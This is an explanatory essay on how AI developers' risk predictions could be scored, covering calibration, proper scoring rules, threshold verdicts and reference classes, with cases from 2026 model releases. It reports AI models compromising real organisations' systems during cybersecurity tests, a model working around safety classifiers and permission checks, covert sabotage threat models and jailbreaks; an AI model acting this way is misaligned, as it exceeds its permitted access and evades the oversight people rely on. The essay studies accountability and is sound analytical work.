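# Holding AI developers accountable for risk predictions when each model and method is new

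## What it takes to score a risk prediction

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish a risk assessment with each new model, estimating how likely their models are to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. They make these estimates either before release or while people are already using the models.

A risk assessment is partly a prediction, and people have long graded predictions by waiting to see what happens. A track record is a series of past predictions by one person or organisation, each matched with its outcome. Weather forecasters have track records, but it is less clear that an AI developer can build one. By the time the outcome of a prediction is known, the developer has usually replaced the model, changed some of the tests and perhaps rewritten its description of the harms it is concerned about.

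### One release, from testing to incident

Anthropic, an American AI developer, released a single model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave a small number of vetted partners Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards.

A developer's evaluation suite is the set of tests it runs on a model to inform its risk assessment. Testing starts well before a release, and Anthropic runs its suite on several snapshots of a model during training. Some tests, such as long virology problems, are run and scored automatically. In others, specialists in biological and chemical defence try to plan an attack with the model's help, then rate how much it helped. Outside groups also test the model.

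The company then compares the results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in its safety framework, that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic ties its thresholds to threat models, which are descriptions of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that computer-security specialists use "threat model" differently, to mean threats to a system.

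Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers models that can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new kind. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though the company found this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also rated the alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model's own misbehaviour leads to catastrophe, as "very low".

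A developer publishes a system card with a model to report on its testing and safety findings. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from all of a developer's models and safeguards together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered even the models that only its own staff use, and the company planned to publish a new one every three to six months. In each system card, Anthropic explains how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report.

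Once people use the model, things may go wrong. At the end of July, seven weeks after the release, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had compromised the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, cited the incidents as the reason for raising the company's rating of alignment risk from very low to low.

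### What changed between June and September

Those two system cards are only twelve weeks apart, but the system had changed. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 into a simulation of the situation in which Mythos 5 had done harm. Both newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates that worried the company. So the record of Mythos 5 is some evidence about Mythos 5.1, but it is hard to say how much, and Anthropic is cautious about how well simulated results apply to the real world.

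Anthropic had also updated a test of virology knowledge so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but on the new version Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not think differences of this size mean anything for weapons risk, and it is probably right. Still, anyone comparing scores across system cards has to know which version of the test produced them. Anthropic also plans to drop a test on evading DNA screening because it doubts that high scores show the designs would work.

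The threat model also changed. In February Anthropic described "sabotage", in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. By September the heading was "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The new wording is not limited to the organisation's own systems, and it requires the model to have some ability to hide its actions from oversight. The descriptions overlap a great deal, but an event could fit one and not the other, and in that case predictions made in February and September are about different things.

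Even the thresholds change. Anthropic revised one in May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the policy's fifth version in under five months.

Statisticians call this non-stationarity, meaning that the process that produces the outcomes, the forecasts or both changes over time. A new model changes the outcomes, and new tests change the forecasts because the developer bases its forecasts on test results. Methods exist for judging forecasters who change, but they all need forecasts that can be checked against outcomes.

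### Four requirements

Ziosi and colleagues note that risk-management standards already call for organisations to compare predicted outcomes with actual ones. Scoring predictions this way requires definite claims, dates, outcomes that someone can check, and enough cases.

A test score has to be interpreted before it becomes a claim about harm. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. From these and other tests, the company concluded only that the model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold. Even a definite conclusion that it had would not have established how likely an attack is. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results alone cannot express it. A rating of "very low" is closer to a claim about likelihood, but nobody knows what frequency of disasters would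 refute it. For sixteen days in June, the summary of the Fable 5 system card gave the rating as "low" while the body gave it as "very low", until the company corrected the summary.

A risk prediction needs an end date because, without one, a claim like "this model will not help anyone build a weapon" could be disproved but never confirmed. Adding "before the end of 2027" lets it be scored either way.

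An outcome can be scored only if someone notices it. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that by the company's own account the earliest of the test incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI, a rival developer, disclosed a similar failure. Anyone who finalized the scores on 1 July would have recorded no incidents for April.

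Finally, scoring risk predictions requires enough cases, because a single outcome is very little evidence of whether a probability was accurate. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecaster may be bad or unlucky.

### Calibration, base rates and scoring rules

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked this for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so the forecaster needed to lower those probabilities.

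Calibration is not enough, however, because a forecaster can achieve it by always predicting the base rate. A base rate is the frequency of an event in a reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new case. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster can say 30% every morning and be calibrated without knowing anything about that particular day.

A scoring rule takes account of calibration and of the ability to tell one day from another. Write *p* for the stated probability of an event and *x* for the outcome, with *x* = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then:

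Brier score = average of (*p* − *x*)²

Logarithmic score = average of ln(*p*) when the event happened and ln(1 − *p*) when it did not

A perfect Brier score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Brier's original scale runs to 2 because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together. A perfect logarithmic score is also 0, but worse scores are negative and have no lower limit.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Ruth forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Tom forecasts 80% on four days, three of which are wet, and 10% on the other six, which are all dry.

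| Days | Outcome | Ruth's forecast | Tom's forecast | Ruth's squared error per day | Tom's squared error per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | rain | 30% | 80% | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 1 | dry | 30% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 6 | dry | 30% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| All 10 (average) | | | | 0.210 | 0.082 |

Tom's Brier score is much better than Ruth's, and so is his logarithmic score, at −0.29 to her −0.61. Ruth is perfectly calibrated and Tom is slightly off, but he scores better because he could tell wet days from dry ones. Meteorologists often convert the Brier score into a skill score, which is the fraction of the gap between a reference forecast's score and a perfect score that the forecaster has closed. With the base rate as the reference, Tom's skill score is (0.210 − 0.082) / 0.210, or about 0.61.

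The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. If Tom had said 1% instead of 80% on one of the wet days, his Brier score would be 0.176, which still beats Ruth's, but his logarithmic score would drop to −0.73 and no longer beat hers. If he had said 0%, his logarithmic score would be minus infinity, and no later success could raise it. This hardly matters for rain, but when a developer puts the chance of a disaster near zero, the choice of rule determines how much one disaster affects the developer's score.

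Both are proper scoring rules. A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts that gives the best expected score to whoever states their true belief; Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but announces *p* expects a score of

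*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. One scores a forecast by the gap between *p* and *x*, without squaring it. Someone who believes an event has a 3% chance then expects a score of 0.03 + 0.94*p*, and does best by announcing 0%. A developer scored this way would have a reason to report every small risk as zero. Brier had this sort of thing in mind when he complained of forecasters "playing the system".

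### The weather forecaster and the AI developer

The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities nationwide since 1965. Its forecasters predict the same kind of event every day, learn the outcome the next day, and can get the base rate from long records. People can forecast well under these conditions. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably.

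An AI developer has only a handful of cases a year on which to score its risk predictions. Anthropic releases models often, and in 2026 it published *System Cards* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April), Fable 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Claude Opus 5 (24 July) and Fable 5.1 (1 September). These five cases are not all independent, because Anthropic based its assessment of Opus 5 partly on the "very low" rating it had given Fable 5, adding that the new model was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. If the rating for Fable 5 was wrong, the rating for Opus 5 probably was too.

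There is also no good base rate, because historical data are sparse or absent for the unlikely, very severe harms that these assessments mostly concern. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that risk analysts may have to rely on expert judgement instead. Scores for different models are also hard to compare, because each new model is a new situation. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, since the weather, for example, is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others.

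Risk predictions are even harder to score when the predicted event never happens. Suppose one developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% for each of ten releases, a competitor puts it at 0.1%, and nothing happens. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, so the competitor has the better (lower) score. A third company that said zero would have beaten both, and the scores would be the same whether the true chance was 1% or zero. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty in expectation, but ten releases are too few for that to show in the scores.

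Some of what developers publish, though, could be predicted and checked regularly, as rain is. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored during internal use. The company could publish the rate it expects from its next model and check the prediction a month later. Its judgement that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a world-leading weapons specialist is harder to check, because the event that would refute it may never happen, or may happen in secret. Which parts of a developer's risk assessment can build a track record, and does a good record on those parts give anyone a reason to trust the rest?

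## What developers predict before release, and whether it can be proved wrong

Developers make several kinds of claims when they release a model, and different evidence would count against each kind. A single demonstration could refute a claim that a model lacks some ability, while a rating of "very low" risk could be consistent with almost any outcome.

### Threshold verdicts

A threshold verdict is a judgement about whether a model reaches a capability threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote about the automation of research that "our models do not meet these capability thresholds". In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents, including one in which Google DeepMind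 stated that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's critical levels.

One demonstration of the ability would refute a "does not reach" verdict, but failed attempts to find the ability are only weak evidence for the verdict, because better prompts or tools might still bring it out. Samadi notes that OpenAI acknowledged this for its o1 model by describing its test results as a lower bound on the risk.

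A verdict that a model reaches a threshold is easier to support. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. During testing, Astra found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI was reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check that they are real. OpenAI still decides how many systems count as "many".

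Even a numerical cut-off leaves room for judgement. Anthropic had said that if a model scored above 0.6 on one test, the test could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, scored 0.613. Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and none of them thought the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The company still concluded that the model was below its risk threshold. An outsider who had chosen 0.6 in advance as the test of that conclusion would have judged it wrong. Anthropic may have been right, since the threshold concerns the work of large teams of top researchers. But METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the risk report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported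 its conclusion.

### "Cannot rule out"

Sometimes a developer instead treats a model as having reached a risk threshold, as a precaution, because it cannot show otherwise. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote of Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". After 25 more days of testing, it no longer expressed that uncertainty. Anthropic had made a similar judgment about Claude Opus 4 and chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and released the model with stronger safeguards. Nine months later, it still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed.

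A developer could say "cannot rule out" about every model and almost never be wrong. OpenAI's August verdict on Astra, for example, was about what the evidence could exclude at the time, so it would still have been correct if further tests had shown that Astra fell well short of the threshold. To prove the verdict wrong, someone would have to show that the evidence available in August already excluded the capability.

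Stating a probability would fix this. On 7 August, OpenAI could have given a 70% chance that it would conclude by 1 October that Astra met the threshold. Twenty such forecasts would show whether its precautionary verdicts tend to be confirmed, although OpenAI itself would decide whether they were.

Google sets an "alert threshold" below its critical level as an early warning. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. Someone who repeats the tests can check that the model reached the alert threshold. The claim that it did not reach the critical level is an ordinary threshold verdict.

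### Rates and later models

Some predictions are about how often something will go wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks "will generally be available for 1 day ...". A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards on a whole range of questions. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it knew of none in more than six months.

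This forecast was followed up, and finding such jailbreaks available on more than about a fifth of days would have counted against it. But it was easy to get right. The words "or less" meant that Anthropic could be wrong in only one direction, and a forecast of one day in a hundred would have looked just as good. Anthropic also admitted that when its contractors found no privately shared jailbreaks, it could not tell whether there were none or whether the contractors had failed to get into the right forums.

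OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates of misbehaviour by the model itself. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If OpenAI predicted that the rate would also halve in real use, someone could check by counting flags. Other rates in the document cannot serve as forecasts because they come from tests that OpenAI deliberately built from difficult conversations. OpenAI warned that these error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

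Claims about future models vary even more. "The models that follow Astra will demand more of us," OpenAI wrote in September, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against that. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training and monitoring and judged that they reflected a standard of rigour "that would be insufficient for more capable future models". That claim can be tested, but the obvious way is to apply the same standard to more capable models, which would be risky.

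The February risk report more usefully lists circumstances that would call its sabotage assessment into doubt. One is a new model trained with at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training. Another is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. A third is a risky use of a new model in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does. None of these predicts harm, but outsiders can use them to judge when to stop relying on the old assessment. This matters because, as *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues, developers can only infer the capabilities of future models from those of existing ones.

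### The four ratings of February 2026

Anthropic also rated the risk from each of four threat models in words.

| Threat model | Rating | Anthropic's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with powerful access | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals, limited ability to hide them, monitoring |
| Automated research that dangerously speeds up a field | Very low | The model could not fully automate research |
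| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Safeguards on the stronger models, limited ability in the weaker ones |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Limited ability to help well-resourced teams |

Anthropic has since raised its assessment of two of these risks, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

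Anthropic applied each rating to both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the level the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The two can differ. For example, if three companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and a terrorist could use any of them, each company's marginal risk is close to zero because the terrorist could easily switch, but the absolute risk may be high.

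The distinction between marginal and absolute ratings affects what counts as a failed prediction. If someone built a weapon with Claude's help, Anthropic could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with a competitor's model, so the marginal rating could still be right. A competitor could also change Anthropic's marginal risk by releasing a dangerous model. The absolute rating avoids both problems, but it describes a hypothetical industry, so evidence from the real industry can test it only indirectly.

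The predicted event is also vaguely defined. Anthropic used "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and declined to adopt the thresholds found in some laws. To grade one of these ratings, someone would have to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic, how much the model must contribute to it, and how probable "very low" is.

### What readers take "very low" to mean

Intelligence agencies found long ago that people can read the same probability phrase differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that his office had written in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they'd had in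 mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to solve the problem by defining its probability terms. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from the panel's reports. Even volunteers who had the definitions gave estimates closer to 50% than the panel intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, found the same tendency across 24 countries. Readers' estimates were closer to the intended meanings when the numbers appeared next to the words in the sentence.

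Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base Rate Effects on the Interpretations of Probability and Frequency Expressions*, also found that people attach a higher number to the same word when the event is common. Nobody knows the base rate for catastrophes, so one reader may take "very low" to mean one in twenty, and another one in a million.

Anthropic uses "very low" loosely. In the February report it rated the risk from automated research "very low", but in the body of the same chapter it called that risk "low for the time being". In April it rated the alignment risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". So Anthropic applies "very low" to at least two levels of risk that it considers different.

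If developers attached probabilities to their risk ratings, readers could judge how much an event should count against a rating. "Very low" could mean 5% a year to one reader and 0.1% to another. Over twenty independent year-long predictions, the chance of at least one disaster would be 64% at the first rate and 2% at the second. A single disaster would therefore be strong evidence that the developer was wrong if "very low" meant 0.1%, but unsurprising if it meant 5%.

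The IPCC's scale would be too coarse for low probabilities, since its lowest category includes both one in a hundred and one in a million. Developers would need categories that each cover about a factor of ten, down to perhaps one in a million.

One objection to numerical predictions is that they would imply more precision than developers have. Anthropic wrote of automated research that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", and I see no reason to doubt it.

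But Kent's colleagues had no consensus either, and the agreed phrase hid that from everyone, including them. A company whose experts disagree can publish the range of their estimates. A shared phrase can also hide disagreement between a company and an outside reviewer. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", adding that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use with no major incidents. Nobody can tell from the phrase whether METR and Anthropic had similar probabilities in mind.

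### When a warning prompts a fix

Suppose a developer predicts a 20% chance that criminals will use its new model in a major attack within a year. In response, it adds strong filters, and no attack happens. The forecast's Brier score is 0.04. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001, which is much better, even though the 20% forecast may have been right about the model without filters.

After its August verdict on Astra, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it later delayed parts of the release. If nobody ever uses Astra in a serious attack, the verdict may look alarmist, even though these precautions may have prevented one.

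A conditional forecast partly addresses this problem. It gives the probability of an event if some condition holds, and the scorer discards it if the condition fails. For example, a developer could predict a 20% chance of the event without filters and a 1% chance with them. Samadi describes how Meta made a similar assessment, without numbers, for its Muse Spark model. Meta judged that the model probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the remaining risk after safeguards was acceptable.

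Meta released the model with safeguards, so real use can test only the second judgement. A developer could therefore exaggerate or understate the danger its safeguards had averted without hurting its track record. Choosing at random when to apply a safeguard would help. A company could do that with a filter against rude language, but could not responsibly do it with a filter against weapons.

The same difficulty affects claims about the past. OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later wrote, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". That may well be true, but nobody can rerun the incident with the safeguards on to check.

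Experiments can sometimes stand in for the missing condition. Anthropic gave volunteers two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The group with Claude scored 63% on average and the other group 25%, although every participant made critical errors. A developer could forecast the result of such a trial and have the forecast scored within days, but the forecast would be about written plans rather than attacks.

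Conditional forecasts work best when the condition is met often. Anthropic pays outside hackers to find jailbreaks, and more than 100 are active in a typical month. It has admitted that fixing the jailbreaks it learned of privately took longer than it had hoped. It could forecast an 80% chance of fixing any newly reported universal jailbreak within two weeks, and each report would add a case to score.

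### Chan's prediction evaluations

In April 2024 Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed the "prediction evaluation" in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. It is a way to collect many predictions and check them before a model is released. Someone runs a first set of tests on a model, and the developer uses the results to predict how the model will do on a second set.

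In Chan's main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model:

1. The developer submits the model and its own test results.
2. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task, with a wider variety of inputs.
3. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored room where they cannot run those tests, and describes the tests to them in detail.
4. The staff predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task.
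5. The regulator compares the predictions with what the model does.

If the staff do little better than chance, they probably don't understand how their test results carry over to new situations. The regulator might then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. This is sensible because some test results are easy to predict, and predicting those well would mean little.

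Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, but that a regulator who punishes underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to exaggerate. With probabilities in place of yes or no, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the regulator multiplies the squared error by *k* whenever the model turns out to have the ability. A developer who believes the probability is *q* then gets the best expected score by announcing

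*p* = *kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*).

With *k* = 5, a developer who believes the probability is 10% should announce about 36%. Chan proposes grading the developer's reasoning as well, or looking for consistent overestimates across many evaluations. A simpler remedy is to keep a proper scoring rule and make the decision cautious instead, for example by requiring extra safeguards whenever the stated probability is above 5%.

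Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worth it. A developer who doubts its tests could simply run more of them, without predicting anything. If all developers are equally bad at predicting, a regulator could not use the scores to tell them apart. Good predictions of the second set of test results also show only some understanding of the model, not of what criminals will do with it in the real world.

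Chan's proposal has had little direct follow-up, and Chan has since worked on other subjects, including incident analysis for AI agents and the measurement of automated AI research. A related forum proposal, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, would require developers to predict their model's outputs on fresh prompts, possibly at regular points during training. The closest existing practice is forecasting by the developers themselves. Anthropic has forecast rare misbehaviour from small tests and compared the forecasts with measurements, and OpenAI has forecast more common failures. No regulator yet plays the role Chan proposed, which is to choose the questions and keep the developer from seeing the answers.

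### One verdict, rewritten

Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". Part of its case was that highly effective public jailbreaks are rare. A version of that part that someone could score might read as follows, with numbers invented for illustration:

> There is a 5% chance that, between 1 March 2026 and 28 February 2027, public universal jailbreaks will work against Claude Opus 4.6 on more than 30 days in total. An outside laboratory will search for jailbreaks every week and try each one on 20 secret questions, which it will choose before the period starts. A jailbreak works if it produces correct, detailed answers to at least 15 of the questions. The laboratory will publish the count by 31 March 2027. If Anthropic withdraws the model early, the days already counted will stand.

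The last sentence is meant to keep a company from cancelling a forecast that is going badly by withdrawing the model. Anthropic can still stop the count by repairing a flaw, so it is predicting how quickly it will respond as well as how strong its safeguards are. The squared error is 0.0025 if the count stays at 30 or below and 0.9025 if it goes higher.

However, the new forecast leaves out most of the original verdict. Anthropic listed seven other ways an attacker might get sustained help, one of them redacted, and the forecast covers none of them. They include stealing the model and abusing the exemptions Anthropic gives to trusted customers. The forecast also leaves out whether anyone would try to build a weapon and whether the model's answers would be enough to succeed. A company that knows it will be scored on public jailbreaks may also focus less on private ones.

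Anthropic could forecast a 0.1% chance that, before the end of 2027, a public inquiry finds that one of its models substantially helped in a chemical or biological attack that killed more than 50 people. This forecast has a date, a probability and a rule for settling it. But even if the true chance were ten times higher, there would still be a 99% chance that no inquiry makes such a finding by then.

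## Whose track record it is: the model, the method, the team or the company

Suppose someone shows in 2027 that Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage rating was much too low. The mistake could count against Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic mainly analysed, or against Claude models in general. It could also count against the tests, the employees who wrote the assessment, Anthropic itself, or METR, which agreed with the rating. These all have different track records, so how much people trust the next rating will depend on which one they look at.

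### Six candidates

A track record is most useful if its owner lasts from one release to the next and makes enough predictions to score. The owner's past accuracy should also be some guide to its future accuracy, and somebody should have to answer for its mistakes. The model, the method, the team and the company each fall short on at least one of these conditions.

| Candidate | Does it last across releases? | How many predictions? | Does accuracy persist? | Who answers for mistakes? |
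|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | No | Few verdicts, perhaps many failure rates | Too short a life to tell | The company |
| Model family | While the company keeps the name | A few a year | Unclear | The company |
| Assessment method | Until the tests change | Many, if several companies use it | Some evidence from forecasting research | Nobody directly |
| Named authors | Until they leave | A few a year | Good evidence, but from other fields | The authors, who may not control the release |
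| Company | Usually | All those it publishes | Unclear, as staff and methods change | The company |
| Outside reviewer | Usually | Many, if several companies give it access | Probably as for authors | The reviewer, mostly through its reputation |

A model's record differs from the others because the model does not make the predictions. If a developer predicts twenty serious failures a month and its model causes none, the model has a good safety record but the developer has a bad prediction record. The model's behaviour is evidence about that model, but it provides little evidence of whether to believe the developer's next prediction.

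A model family such as Claude Opus lasts longer than a single model, but the company decides which models get the name, and it may train two of them quite differently. The company could also avoid being judged on a family's bad record by starting a new one.

Forecasting researchers evaluate methods separately from the models those methods produce, and an AI assessment method could build a track record quickly if several companies applied it to all their models. But a method has to stay the same long enough to be scored, and Anthropic changed one of its virology tests within twelve weeks.

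### One release with four records

Choosing whether to judge the track record of the model, the method, the team or the company means choosing a reference class, which philosophers have long known is hard. Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that people can classify the same event in different ways, and that its probability can change with the classification.

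Imagine a lab that releases a new coding model and predicts that outside testers will find no universal jailbreak in it within 90 days. Labs have made predictions like this before, with the following (invented) results:

| Reference class | Predictions that held | Share |
|---|---|---|
| This model family | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| This lab | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Labs using this assessment method | 14 of 20 | 70% |
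| All labs | 51 of 66 | 77% |

A risk prediction about a new release can be judged by the track record of the model family, the method, the team or the company. These records can differ so much that the lab truthfully advertises a perfect record for the model family while a critic correctly points out that half of the lab's predictions have been wrong.

Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike and leaves fewer of them. The model family contains the most similar cases, but there are only two. A lab whose predictions hold half the time would still get both right a quarter of the time. The class of all labs has 66 cases, but it may include careless labs, models that could barely write code, and models that hardly anyone tried to break.

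People usually treat this as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class of cases. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations have it too, including subjectivism, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. So a developer probably can't avoid the problem by calling its forecast "expert judgement", because its experts still have to decide which earlier models the new one resembles.

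*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when someone predicts many individual cases at once, as a bank does with loan applicants, but cannot solve it for a single case. AI developers release too few models to gain much from these tools.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between a narrow class and a broad one. It takes a weighted average of the two records and gives the narrow one more weight as it grows:

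estimate = *w* × own average + (1 − *w*) × group average, with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of scored predictions the lab has made, and *k* is the number it would need for its own record to count as much as the group's.

The lab in the example has six scored verdicts, three of which held, so its own average is 50%. The other labs' predictions held 48 times out of 60, so the group average is 80%. With *k* = 12, the lab's own record gets a weight of 6/18, or one third:

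1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 80% = 70%

Adding twelve imaginary verdicts, 80% of them correct, to the lab's six real ones would give the same answer. If the lab eventually had 24 verdicts and half were correct, its own record would get a weight of two thirds and the estimate would fall to 60%.

The right value of *k* depends on how much labs differ. If some are excellent and others hopeless, the group average says little about any particular lab, and *k* should be small. A common assumption is that the labs' underlying success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The variance of those rates is then *m*(1 − *m*)/(*k* + 1), where *m* is the group average. For the example, that gives:

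| *k* | Typical spread between labs (standard deviation) | Weight on the lab's own record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 percentage points | 0.75 | 57.5% |
| 12 | 11 percentage points | 0.33 | 70% |
| 54 | 5 percentage points | 0.10 | 77% |

A statistician would need long records from many labs to measure the spread. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so any value of *k* would be partly a guess.

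The formula also treats the six verdicts as independent. Anthropic based its rating of Opus 5 partly on its rating of Fable 5. If the imaginary lab also based some verdicts partly on others, its six verdicts might contain only as much information as three. With *n* = 3, the estimate rises to 74%.

Labs also choose what to predict, so a lab could get a good average score by making only easy predictions. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, distinguish performance from skill because a forecaster's score depends on the questions, just as a basketball player's score in one game depends on the opponent and on chance. Forecasting tournaments can give everyone the same questions, but AI developers each make predictions about their own models.

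Partial pooling is also better for predicting results than for assigning blame. The lab's 70% estimate is higher because its competitors were accurate. That is reasonable when predicting whether the lab's next verdict will hold, but the competitors' successes are irrelevant to whether a regulator should penalise the lab for its three failures.

### How well skill persists in people

The best evidence that a forecaster's past accuracy predicts future accuracy comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran for five university teams from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. The volunteers gave probabilities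 for events such as leadership changes and economic shocks, and IARPA graded them with Brier scores.

Each year the Good Judgment Project named its most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. If their accuracy had been luck, most should have dropped back towards the average the following year. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% kept their status. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

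Other measures give different figures. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews an analysis of 515 of the project's forecasters, who had answered an average of 43 questions each. When the researchers randomly split the questions into two sets, forecasters' accuracy on one set correlated at 0.75 with their accuracy on the other. But the correlation between forecasters' rankings in consecutive seasons was only 0.37 in one comparison and 0.44 in another. The analyses used different measures, so the gap is hard to interpret, but some of it may be because volunteers had more time to forecast in one year than in the next.

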